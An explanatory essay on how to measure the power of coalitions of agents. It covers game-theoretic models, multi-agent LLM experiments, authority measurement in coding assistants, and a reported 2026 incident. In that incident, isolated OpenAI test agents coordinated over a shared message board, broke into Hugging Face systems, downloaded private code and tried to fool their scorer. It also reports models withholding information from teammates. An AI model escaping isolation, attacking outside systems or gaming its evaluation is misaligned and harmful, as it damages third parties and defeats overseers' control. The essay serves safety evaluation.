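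*Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) increases the number of agents from 100 to 500 in a simulation meant to be realistic rather than to solve a task. The realism score rose from 82.9% to 85.3% in a design that kept the agents different from one another, but only from 81.8% to 82.0% in one that let them become more alike.

Combining different models can also improve performance. *MoCo* (2026) covers 25 datasets and finds that most methods for combining models beat models working alone in 61% of settings on average.

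### What the experiments say about power functions

A success rate can serve as the value π(S, x) of a power function, where S is the team and x lists each member's computing budget. If two agents join one that has 4,800 tokens and the three split that total equally, the first agent loses two thirds of its budget. A lower success rate would therefore violate neither kind of monotonicity.

| Comparison | Number of agents | Tokens per agent | Property it tests |
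|---|---|---|---|
| Same total budget | 1 → 3 | 4,800 → 1,600 | Neither |
| Newcomers bring their own budget | 1 → 3 | 4,800 → 4,800 | Coalition monotonicity |
| Same team, larger budget | 3 → 3 | 1,600 → 4,800 | Resource monotonicity |

In the preprint, the number of turns grows roughly in proportion to (n + 0.5)^1.72, where n is the number of agents, so a team of nine needs about 5.6 times as many turns as a team of three. If the total number of tokens stays the same, each turn gets less than a fifth as many. In a smaller experiment with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, but the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller team size when its agents worked without an orchestrator. *MECoBench* (2026) finds that performance similarly rises and then falls as teams grow from one to five agents that act in simulated physical environments and share a fixed number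 of steps.

The experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to testing coalition monotonicity, because each added agent gets three turns of its own. The fall in the formal logic score from 59% with one agent to 25% with eight is therefore evidence that this team's power is not monotone in membership. The fall depends on all eight agents having to speak. If seven could stay silent, the group would keep at least the single agent's 59%, as the monotone cover requires.

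Resource monotonicity can fail if a model's ability counts as a resource. In the preprint's web tasks, decentralised teams that mixed stronger and weaker Claude models succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 37% for teams of only the stronger model. Replacing the weaker members with stronger ones therefore lowered the success rate. Mixing Gemini models showed no such benefit. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports a larger reversal between teams that each used a single model. Teams of OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while teams of the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Some capable models withheld information from teammates even though sharing it would not have disadvantaged them.

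How a team combines its members' work matters as much in these experiments as in the contest between A, B and C. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) studies teams that succeed only if every member acts correctly. With the model Sol, each agent in a team of ten was right 96% of the time, but the team succeeded only 69% of the time, close to the 66.5% expected if their errors were independent. With Claude Opus 4.8, individual accuracy itself fell from 89% in teams of two to 15% in teams of ten.

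The same agents can also have very different success rates depending on how they are organised. On the web tasks, independent teams succeeded 21% of the time and decentralised teams 35%. A measured success rate is therefore the value of a team under one design. A poor result does not prove that the coalition is weak, because the same agents might do much better under another design.

Success on a benchmark does not measure strength in a conflict. In PlanCraft, a single agent solves 57% of the tasks and a centralised team solves 28%, but neither faces an opponent. The team might still beat the single agent in a contest where the team could attack several targets at once. To estimate what a coalition can guarantee, researchers would have to let other agents try to stop it.

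The researchers chose the members of these teams and assigned their roles, so the agents could not choose to work alone. A single agent that solves twice as many PlanCraft tasks as a centralised team would have good reason to do so.

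## Whether a powerful coalition holds together

Agents who can choose their partners may leave a strong coalition or throw some of its members out. The coalition's total strength shows whether it can beat its rivals, but not whether it will stay together afterwards.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, study this problem for dictatorships, where no court can hold the members of a ruling group to their promises. Their model has these rules:

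- Each agent has a fixed power, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' powers.
- Any group with more than half of the total power can expel everyone else.
- Expelled agents get nothing and can't return, and the survivors may then expel one another by the same rule.
- When the expulsions stop, the remaining agents share a prize in proportion to their power.

Every agent foresees the later expulsions. A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group inside it both has more than half of the coalition's power and is itself self-enforcing. This definition is recursive, but it refers only to smaller groups, so one can start with single agents, which are always self-enforcing, and work up to larger coalitions. This definition ignores ties.

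### Three agents who can't trust one another

Suppose three agents have powers of 3, 4 and 5.

| Pair | Power of the pair | Power of the third agent | Who would end up ruling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 3 | 5 |

Any two agents can expel the third. But the stronger of the two would then have more than half of the remaining power and would expel the weaker, who foresees this and refuses to take part. No agent can act alone, because none has more than half of the total power of 12. The three therefore stay together and get 25%, 33% and 42% of the prize.

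Distrust between agents 3 and 4 protects agent 5. If they could sign a binding agreement not to expel each other, they would expel agent 5 and raise their shares to 43% and 57%.

The result also depends on how far ahead the agents look. A short-sighted agent 3 would join 4 to get the 43% and then lose everything. Jandoc (2016), in *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, tested a simplified game of this kind on people and found that they behaved more strategically as they gained experience.

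### Leaving out the strongest agent

If agent D joins with a power of 10, the total rises to 22, and a group needs more than 11 to expel the others. The agents with powers 3, 4 and 5 have 12 between them and are self-enforcing, so they expel D. D can't break them up by offering two of them a place in a new coalition, because it is stronger than any two of them combined and would then expel both.

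The table shows what happens to D at other levels of power. If several majorities are self-enforcing, the ruling coalition is the one with the least total power. Any two majorities have a member in common, who gets a larger share in the weaker one.

| D's power | Ruling coalition | D's share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3, 4 and 5 | 0% |
| 2 | D, 3 and 4 | 22% |
| 4.5 | D, 3 and 4 | 39% |
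| 6 | 3, 4 and 5 | 0% |
| 10 | 3, 4 and 5 | 0% |
| 13 | D alone | 100% |

The power function here is a plain sum, so it is monotone. But as D's power grows, its share rises, drops to zero and then jumps to the whole prize. If D had a power of 10, it would gain by giving up more than half of that power, if the others could see it was gone. An earlier version of the paper, *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), notes that people may "give up their guns" for this reason.

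The strongest agent doesn't always lose. When four agents have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three strongest expel the weakest, because the agents with powers 4 and 7 can together hold off the agent with power 10.

### Why one more member breaks a coalition

Adding one agent to a self-enforcing coalition increases its power but always breaks it up. If the newcomer is weaker than the coalition, the old members are a self-enforcing majority and expel it. If the newcomer is stronger, it is a majority by itself and expels them. Removing one member also breaks up a self-enforcing coalition. If the remaining members did hold together, adding that member back would give a coalition that doesn't, but the original coalition does. Small changes in power matter much less. For example, agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5.5 still stay together.

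Acemoglu and colleagues show that when all agents are almost equally powerful, a ruling coalition must have 2ᵏ − 1 members, such as 1, 3, 7 or 15. Groups of four, five and six fail because three members can form a majority and expel the rest. A group of seven holds together because any smaller majority within it has four, five or six members, and groups of those sizes fail. Out of ten such agents, seven rule and expel the other three.

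Requiring a larger majority to expel members can make weak members less safe. Suppose three agents have power 3, 4 and 5. Under simple majority rule, 4 won't join 5 in expelling 3, because 5 could then expel 4. If expulsion instead takes more than 60% of the total power, 5 can't expel 4, because 5 has only 56% of their combined power. Together, 4 and 5 have 75% of the three agents' power, so they expel 3.

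Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the model with Stalin's Politburo, which they represent as five agents with powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. Agent 20 has slightly less than half of the total power. The other four have 22 together, but Agent 10 won't join an attack on Agent 20, because Agents 3, 4 and 5 would expel it next. All five therefore stay. If any of the four weaker agents dies, Agent 20 has a majority and rules alone. If Agent 20 dies, the three weakest expel Agent 10, much as the other leaders removed and executed Beria within months of Stalin's death. Acemoglu and colleagues chose the numbers to fit the history, and nobody measured these men's power, so the example shows how the mechanism works but doesn't test it.

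### When the losers can regroup

Expelled agents disappear from that model but stay in the game in *Coalition formation under power relations* (Piccione and Razin, 2009). The paper uses only a ranking, not numbers, to determine which of any two separate coalitions is more powerful. The ranking must be separable, meaning that if A beats B and C beats D, and no agent belongs to two of these coalitions, then A and C together beat B and D together. The sum and the champion function satisfy this condition, but the average doesn't. Under a separable ranking, a coalition that beats another also beats any part of it.

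Agents in this model care only about their rank in society. Members of a more powerful coalition rank above members of a weaker one, and within a coalition stronger agents rank higher.

Number seven agents from 1, the strongest, to 7, the weakest, and suppose that a larger coalition always beats a smaller one.

| Step | Coalitions, most powerful first | Ranking of the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {1, 3, 5, 7}, {2, 6}, {4} | 1, 3, 5, 7, 2, 6, 4 |
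| 3, 5 and 7 drop agent 1 | {3, 5, 7}, {2, 6}, {1}, {4} | 3, 5, 7, 2, 6, 1, 4 |
| The other four unite | {1, 2, 4, 6}, {3, 5, 7} | 1, 2, 4, 6, 3, 5, 7 |

Agents 3, 5 and 7 each gain one place by dropping agent 1. The other four then retaliate, and those three end up last. If the three expect this, they keep the original order. Piccione and Razin call such an order stable. The core is too strict to be useful here because it ignores retaliation. When larger coalitions always win, no arrangement of seven or more agents is in the core.

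Some orders are stable under every separable ranking that leaves the agents' individual order unchanged. One can be built by putting every second agent in the top coalition, starting with the strongest, then doing the same with the agents left over. The only choice is where to place the weakest remaining agent. The top coalition beats all the others combined because agent 1 is stronger than agent 2, agent 3 is stronger than agent 4, and so on. In the example, the second-strongest agent ends up in fifth place.

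These orders depend heavily on their leader. If agent 1 is removed, the same procedure gives {2, 4, 6}, {3, 7} and {5}, so the former members of the top coalition fall to fourth, fifth and sixth place. Removing agent 7 instead leaves the other agents' places unchanged.

For agents with powers of 10, 5, 4 and 3, this theory reverses the earlier result. Agent 10 always ranks first, in a coalition with agent 4. Agent 4 has no reason to join 5 and 3 against 10, since it is already second and would still be second, behind 5. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, agent 4 can't safely side with agent 10, because 10 would then expel it and take the whole prize. So even with the same four powers, whether the others exclude the strongest agent depends on what they want and what happens to losers.

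### When the stronger side can lose

In both models, the more powerful side always wins. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, let chance play a part. If attackers with total power a fight defenders with total power d, the attackers win with probability

aᵅ / (aᵅ + dᵅ).

This kind of formula is called a contest success function. The exponent α determines how much a lead in power matters. An agent with power 5 beats one with power 4 in 56% of fights if α = 1, 61% if α = 2 and 90% if α = 10. As α grows, the model approaches that of Acemoglu and colleagues.

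At peace, agents share the prize in proportion to their power. When α is above 1, the stronger of two agents always prefers to fight, because its chance of winning exceeds its share. Two allies who eliminate a third therefore know that they will fight each other next. They may attack anyway. These are the expected shares for agents 3, 4 and 5 with α = 2:

| | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
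| Peace | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| 3 and 4 attack 5 | 0.238 | 0.424 | 0.338 |
| 3 and 5 attack 4 | 0.212 | 0.200 | 0.588 |
| 4 and 5 attack 3 | 0.100 | 0.351 | 0.549 |

Only the last attack benefits both attackers. Agent 4 has a 90% chance of winning the first fight and then a 39% chance of beating agent 5. Its overall chance of taking the prize is therefore about 35%, which is worth slightly more than the third it would get in peacetime. So the trio, which was stable when power alone decided the outcome, breaks up. Once α passes about 2.8, agent 4 expects less from this alliance than from its peacetime share, and it refuses to join.

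A higher α creates a different danger, because one agent can draw another into a fight it would rather avoid. With α = 4, agent 3 would prefer peace, but agent 4 can attack agent 5 without agent 3's agreement. Agent 3 can then stay out and fight the winner, which gives it a 15% chance of the prize, or join agent 4, which gives it 19%. It joins, though peace would have given it 25%, and agent 4's chance rises from 33% to 60%.

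Polborn and Polborn also find that very weak agents stay out of fights between two strong ones, and that among three agents of nearly equal power, any two have reason to attack the third. They conclude that stable trios are rare and require clear differences in power and a moderate α.

Stable trios may be even rarer than that. One of the paper's examples of stability has powers of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 with α = 2.2. Under its rules, the strongest agent can attack the middle one, win 62% of the time, and then beat the weakest 97% of the time. Attacking raises the strongest agent's expected share from 50% at peace to 60%. The weakest agent stays out, because joining the middle one would lower its chance of winning overall from 3.5% to 2.3%.

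Making war more damaging doesn't necessarily hold a coalition of three agents together. If two of them would lose too much by fighting each other, they can trust each other not to fight once the third is gone, which makes them more willing to eliminate it.

### When a coalition's value depends on how outsiders group

If agents 3, 4 and 5 all fight one another with α = 2, agent 5 wins with probability 25 / (9 + 16 + 25), or 50%. If 3 and 4 fight as one side, agent 5's chance falls to 25 / (49 + 25), or 34%. No characteristic function can describe this contest, because it would give agent 5 the same value however the other agents are grouped.

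In a partition function, the value v(C; P) of a coalition C depends on both its members and the grouping P of all the agents. Robert Thrall and William Lucas studied games of this form in 1963. A partition function for ten agents has 562,595 values, compared with 1,023 for a characteristic function.

A merger can also help the agents outside it. Jandoc gives the example of a cartel that sells less to raise the price, which also increases its competitors' profits. Suppose three firms have no costs, and the price is 12 minus the total amount they sell. Each independent seller chooses the amount that maximises its profit, given what the others sell.

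| Grouping | Profits |
|---|---|
| Three separate firms | 9 each |
| Two firms merged, one outside | 16 for the pair, 16 for the outsider |
| All three merged | 36 in total |

When two firms merge, their joint profit falls from 18 to 16, while the outsider's rises from 9 to 16. A lone firm is therefore worth 9 or 16, depending on whether the other two merge. Its max-min value is 0, since hostile outsiders could sell enough to push the price to zero.

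Whether the three-firm cartel survives depends on these numbers and on how the remaining members would react if one left. Each member gets 12 if they share equally. A firm would leave if the other two would stay together, because it would then get 16. It would stay if its departure would break up the whole cartel, because it would then get only 9. Jandoc reports the same contrast from work by the economist Francis Bloch.

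### Coalitions of language-model agents

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, studied which groups language-model agents choose to form. They ran 2,400 episodes with six agents, two each based on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. These models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones.

In each episode, the agents divided into groups to answer a question that called for mathematics, factual knowledge or logic. Each agent chose whether to stay in its group or move, but only one agent could move per round. The episode ended when no agent chose to move or after 30 rounds. Guo and colleagues compared six ways of making this choice, running 400 episodes with each. Their own protocol, Coalition-of-Thought, has an agent compare the groups' skills, look for gaps, estimate performance, consider coordination overhead and then state a preference.

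| Method | Stable partitions | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | 58% |
| Ask for a preference directly | 41.8% | 72% |
| Greedy choice of the best immediate value | 52.1% | 69% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 75% |
| Majority of several lines of reasoning | 62.7% | 77% |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 81% |

With the new protocol, the share of stable partitions fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten. Groups of only Claude agents were stable 81.2% of the time, more often than mixed groups, but answered fewer questions correctly.

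"Stable" here means Nash-stable, so no single agent prefers to join another group or work alone. Guo and colleagues checked this by asking the agents each question three times and taking the majority answer. The 73.2% is therefore the share of episodes in which every agent said it was content, which doesn't show that every agent was in its best group.

In the study, a group's value is the average of its best scores in the three skills, minus a coordination cost of 0.15k^1.3 for k members, and the members share it equally. The first GPT-4 agent is worth 0.57 alone but gets at most 0.19 in any pair. The other five agents also do better alone, so by this formula the only stable outcome is for all six to work alone. Yet the groups had 2.1 members on average. The greedy method should have separated the agents every time, so its 52.1% is hard to explain.

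The results are more informative about consistency. When a question was repeated, agents gave the same preference 64% of the time under direct questioning and 86% of the time under Coalition-of-Thought. Across the methods, stability rose almost exactly in line with this rate of agreement. When Guo and colleagues raised the randomness of the models' output, stability under their protocol fell to 41.5%. An agent will keep moving if its preferences keep changing, but it will stay put and count as stable even if it makes the same mistake every time.

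Nash stability also covers only moves by one agent at a time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) points out that a Nash-stable partition may still contain a group that would gain by moving together. In the coalition of 3, 4, 5 and 10, for example, none of the four agents has enough power to gain by acting alone, but three of them gain by expelling the fourth.

The agents in the study couldn't expel anyone or turn newcomers away. They also had no reason to worry about what their partners would do next, whereas agents 3, 4 and 5 stay together because of that worry. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that language-model agents remain largely untested in settings where they must cooperate for a while to compete later.

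## Choosing a power function for deployed agents

People who deploy AI agents usually pick the team themselves, so they worry less about members leaving than about what the team can do. They tend to face three questions, and each requires a different power function.

| Question | Suitable power function | Effect of adding agents |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents should do this job? | Net value: the value of the work minus all costs | Can raise or lower it |
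| What is the most that these agents could do? | Best value of any subset, with skills pooled | Never lowers it |
| Could this group prevail over that one? | Relative power: each side's strength against the other | Depends on how the other side responds |

Suppose A and B have complementary skills, while C can do a little alone but hinders them. Each agent costs 1 to run.

| Agents | Value of their work | Net value | Best value of any subset |
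|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A and B | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| A and C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B and C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Testing each agent alone gives values of at most 2, and testing the full team gives 6. Even together, these tests don't show that A and B reach 9 without C. An employer should run only A and B. A safety evaluator should use the monotone cover, in the last column, and assume that the full team can reach 9.

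Net value is also a poor safety limit because a team that looks useless as a worker can still succeed at a forbidden task if it tries repeatedly. A team that succeeds in 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. The best value of any subset is equally unhelpful for staffing, because adding an agent never lowers it.

Neither function determines which group would win a contest. If a group of guards doubles its strength from 10 to 20 while the intruders go from 5 to 30, the guards are stronger than before but now lose. It's also possible for X to beat Y, Y to beat Z and Z to beat X, if each group is good at countering one other group's methods. A single number per group can't represent this cycle, so an evaluator would need the result of every pairing.

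### Estimating the values

Twenty agents form 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty coalitions, and running each one for a minute would take about two years. If every agent evaluated all the coalitions it belongs to, as some early distributed methods required, the total would be ten times higher. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* instead assigns exactly one member to evaluate each coalition. It uses a member on the grounds that an agent has no reason to be accurate about a group it will never join, though a member may still have a reason to exaggerate the coalition's value.

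An agent's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join. Calculating it exactly is #P-hard in general, as *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) notes, so no known method is fast on every large case. It is usually estimated from a random sample of joining orders instead. For twenty agents, 100 orders take 2,000 runs, one each time an agent joins. If an agent's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.3 across orders, the standard error is 0.03 after 100 orders and 0.015 after 400.

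Refinements such as sampling each coalition size separately only reduce the number of coalitions. Each sampled coalition still has to run, as *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) points out in valuing sources of training data. *AgentSHAP* (2025) estimates the importance of an agent's tools by removing each one in turn and then trying random subsets. With eight tools it needs 130 evaluations instead of 256, but sampling the same proportion of subsets for twenty tools would take more than 500,000. It also scores each subset by how closely its answer resembles the answer with all the tools. No subset can then score higher than the full set, so it misses cases like that of A and B.

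*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) avoids this by defining a coalition's value as the accuracy the system reaches when only its members may take part. The agents are models of different sizes that propose strategies, vote on one another's proposals and share a memory. Turning on the memory lowered the Shapley value of the largest model (32 billion parameters) and generally raised those of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. An agent's contribution therefore depends on the setup and may not carry over to a different one.

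To choose agents for a task, Eslami's *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* proposes calculating Shapley values from net value instead of quality, so that an expensive agent gets less credit. A model trained on the Shapley values from finished tasks would then predict whether an agent is worth contacting for the next task.

An average contribution can still be misleading. In the example above, C's Shapley value before running costs is 0.33, because C adds 2 in four of the six possible orders and subtracts 3 in the other two. Yet dropping C from the full team raises the team's value from 6 to 9.

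Averages are even less useful for finding a rare dangerous ability. Suppose the ability needs three particular agents out of twenty. If extra members never interfere, running the full team once reveals it. If any extra member prevents it, a randomly chosen coalition has about one chance in a million of being the right trio. Testing every group of up to three agents takes 1,350 runs, which is feasible, but this is enough only if the evaluator has reason to think that no dangerous ability needs a larger group.

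When extra members never hurt, a group with no unnecessary members can also be found quickly. The procedure starts with the full team and tries removing each agent once, leaving an agent out if the rest still succeed without it. For twenty agents, this takes at most 21 runs. However, it finds only one such group, and there can be as many as 184,756.

All these counts assume that one run is enough. If a coalition shows an ability in only 5% of runs, an evaluator needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, and the 1,350 runs become almost 80,000. Picking the best of many noisy scores tends to overestimate ability instead, since the top score was probably lucky, so an evaluator should run that coalition again.

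### The smallest group that can bring something about

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses minimal sufficient coalitions to measure what coding assistants and the people around them can do. The participants, called principals, may be the user, the assistant or a language model that reviews the assistant's requests. A coalition of principals is sufficient for an outcome if the system's rules let its members bring that outcome about without anyone else, and it is minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient.

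In the banking example, a case handler who can pay clients directly is a minimal coalition of one. If the handler can only request payments and a reviewer can only approve them, the minimal coalition has two members, although the bank can make the same payments as before.

Chen and colleagues derive three measures from these coalitions:

- System authority: the share of a fixed list of outcomes that some group can bring about.
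- Authority separation: the size of the smallest sufficient group, averaged over the outcomes that are possible.
- Principal authority: for each outcome, 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes the participant, or 0 if there is none, averaged over the whole list.

Their list has 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a file of credentials. They inspected the source code of three coding assistants, OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI, and ran experiments in simulated environments, covering 13 configurations in all. These are some of the results:

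| Configuration | Possible outcomes (of 599) | Average number of participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks the user or a model for approval | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, building or planning mode | 537 | 1.000 |
| Gemini, default | 552 | 1.857 |
| Gemini, default with model review | 552 | 2.837 |
| Gemini, "Yolo" mode | 552 | 1.013 |
| Gemini, "Yolo" mode with model review | 552 | 1.993 |

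Full access in Codex adds only two outcomes and mainly changes who has to agree. The assistant alone can bring about 53% of the outcomes in the approval modes and all of them with full access. OpenCode's planning mode restricts file editing, but every outcome is still within reach of a single participant because the assistant has other routes to the same results. Gemini's planning mode removes most of these routes, leaving only 76 outcomes.

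Adding an agent can leave the main assistant's authority unchanged or reduce it. When Codex starts a helper in the approval modes, the main assistant keeps its principal authority of 0.764 and the helper has the same authority, since either can act alone. Adding a reviewer to Gemini's "Yolo" mode lowers the main assistant's authority from 0.916 to 0.468, because the assistant needs the reviewer for almost everything.

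The Shapley value gives two agents 1/2 each, whether either can bring about an outcome alone or both must take part. Principal authority gives them 1 each in the first case and 1/2 each in the second, since it measures capacity and need not add up to a fixed total. This makes it the better measure for someone who wants to prevent a single agent from acting alone.

Chen and colleagues measure which outcomes are possible, not how likely or harmful they are, and give every outcome the same weight. If they missed a route to an outcome, the system can do more than they report, or needs fewer participants to do it. They count even a careless reviewer as a full participant, although they cite Anthropic's finding that people accept most permission prompts. A reviewer may also have power of its own, as in Codex, where the reviewing model can bring about 134 of the outcomes alone.

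### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security weaknesses. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck discovered they could leave each other messages through a shared internal service.

The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

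The evidence for a division of labour is good. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. During the attack, agents specialised in separate lines of work, and several others directed them.

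The agents also developed rules for shared resources, such as naming an owner, asking others to hold off and allowing vetoes. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding, so a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. In other cases, the rules failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and then went ahead, and some agents overwrote each other's work.

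METR judges that the group reached milestones that agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, even if they ran for a very long time. The most convincing cases are experiments in which an agent risked failing its own task to produce information that only the others could use. A lone agent would have had no reason to run these experiments. OpenAI also describes agents that shared discoveries and built on one another's progress.

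It is much less clear how much the size of the group mattered. Seven hundred agents took part, but the minimal sufficient coalition may have been far smaller, since one agent found working credentials and later the first way in, and another made the next major advance. Finding out would require repeating the test with one agent, or ten, and the same total computing time. Neither report contains such a comparison.

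The two reports also differ on whether the group succeeded. OpenAI writes that the group "successfully completed its objectives", which is true of the break-in. But METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test scored them, and that they never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period it studied. METR adds that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped with this goal and how much was a distraction. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment on July 12, possibly before they could finish. METR also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and it warns that these readers may have overstated how impressive and well coordinated the group was.

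Testing the agents one at a time did not measure the most they could do together. The relevant set was every agent that could reach the shared service, whether or not anyone had intended them to work as a team. The safety criterion for combined capabilities would also apply to this set.

Who would prevail depends as much on the defenders as on the attackers. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until July 20. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If that is right, the same 700 agents might have achieved very little against better-prepared defenders.

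The agents also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In OpenAI's later tests, agents running with the production version's instructions and software could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise other systems. That figure measures how agents tend to behave, so it does not lower the limit on what they could do.

### What copies add

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Like agents with duplicated skills, copies add working time and attempts but no new skills, and the extra attempts help less because copies share errors. If all twenty attempts at the forbidden task succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one success would be 10%, instead of the 88% for independent attempts.

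Within hours, agents on the board had worked out the answers that the scorer would accept. They held them back because they shared a belief that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way. Hundreds of agents spent days on this supposed obstacle. By METR's account, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting the answers.

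This doesn't prove that copying caused the error. The agents took the belief from a paper about the test and then repeated it to one another, so agents based on different models might have made the same mistake. But adding more agents with the same sources did not correct it.

Being alike may also have helped the agents cooperate. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed to have far too little context, and suggests this is because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, copies need less effort to coordinate than a mixed team, which raises their net value, though their shared errors lower it.

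A copy is least useful as a check on the original. Suppose an assistant makes a harmful mistake in 10% of tasks. If an independent reviewer misses a tenth of these mistakes, they get through in 1% of tasks, but if a copy misses 80% of them, they get through in 8%. *AuthorityLens* would count either reviewer as one additional participant. METR had a similar problem in its own investigation when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, because the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

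### Will groups of AI agents be much stronger than their members?

The argument that groups are stronger than individuals starts from human organisations. No single person could have landed on the Moon or eradicated smallpox. Even if 100 people working together are only ten times as strong as one, the strongest actor is still a team. The same should hold for AI systems, however capable each one is.

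Running copies can still be worthwhile for an AI system that could use the same computing power to become smarter, for two reasons. First, training a new model has cost far more than running an existing one, so a developer or system that spends heavily on training can add copies for a small fraction of the total. Second, a group can make many decisions at once, which helps when speed matters.

This argument supports some gain from teamwork, but not necessarily a large one. If strength grows with the square root of the number of agents, 100 agents have a strength of 10 and two groups of 50 have about 7.1 each. The large group wins a contest against either half, but on separate jobs the two halves are worth 14.1 in total. People form organisations partly because nobody can copy or enlarge a person, so the analogy is also loose. In the experiments on team size, some teams did much worse than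 one agent, so the gain can even be negative.

On the other hand, coordination takes time and resources, and members with different aims may shirk, withhold information or defect. Today's AI systems can't merge into a single agent. If their ability to coordinate improves gradually and unevenly across systems, power should concentrate in AI groups slowly enough for people to notice and respond. Agents with different goals may also do better by trading and obeying common laws than by fighting, as people and firms usually do.

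However, gradual improvement doesn't rule out a group that eventually acts as one, and people may see the signs without responding. On June 27, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. In July, more than 50 agents were using a new board within hours of its first message.

The incident also weakens the expectation that separate agents will fail to cooperate. Each agent had its own task, yet METR found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some agents refused, including one quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, which recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part.

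But these agents had little reason to compete, because a way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them and one agent's success took nothing from another. Unlike the agents with powers 3, 4 and 5, they had no prize to divide and no reason to fear their partners after a victory, so their cooperation is weak evidence about groups in which only some members can win.
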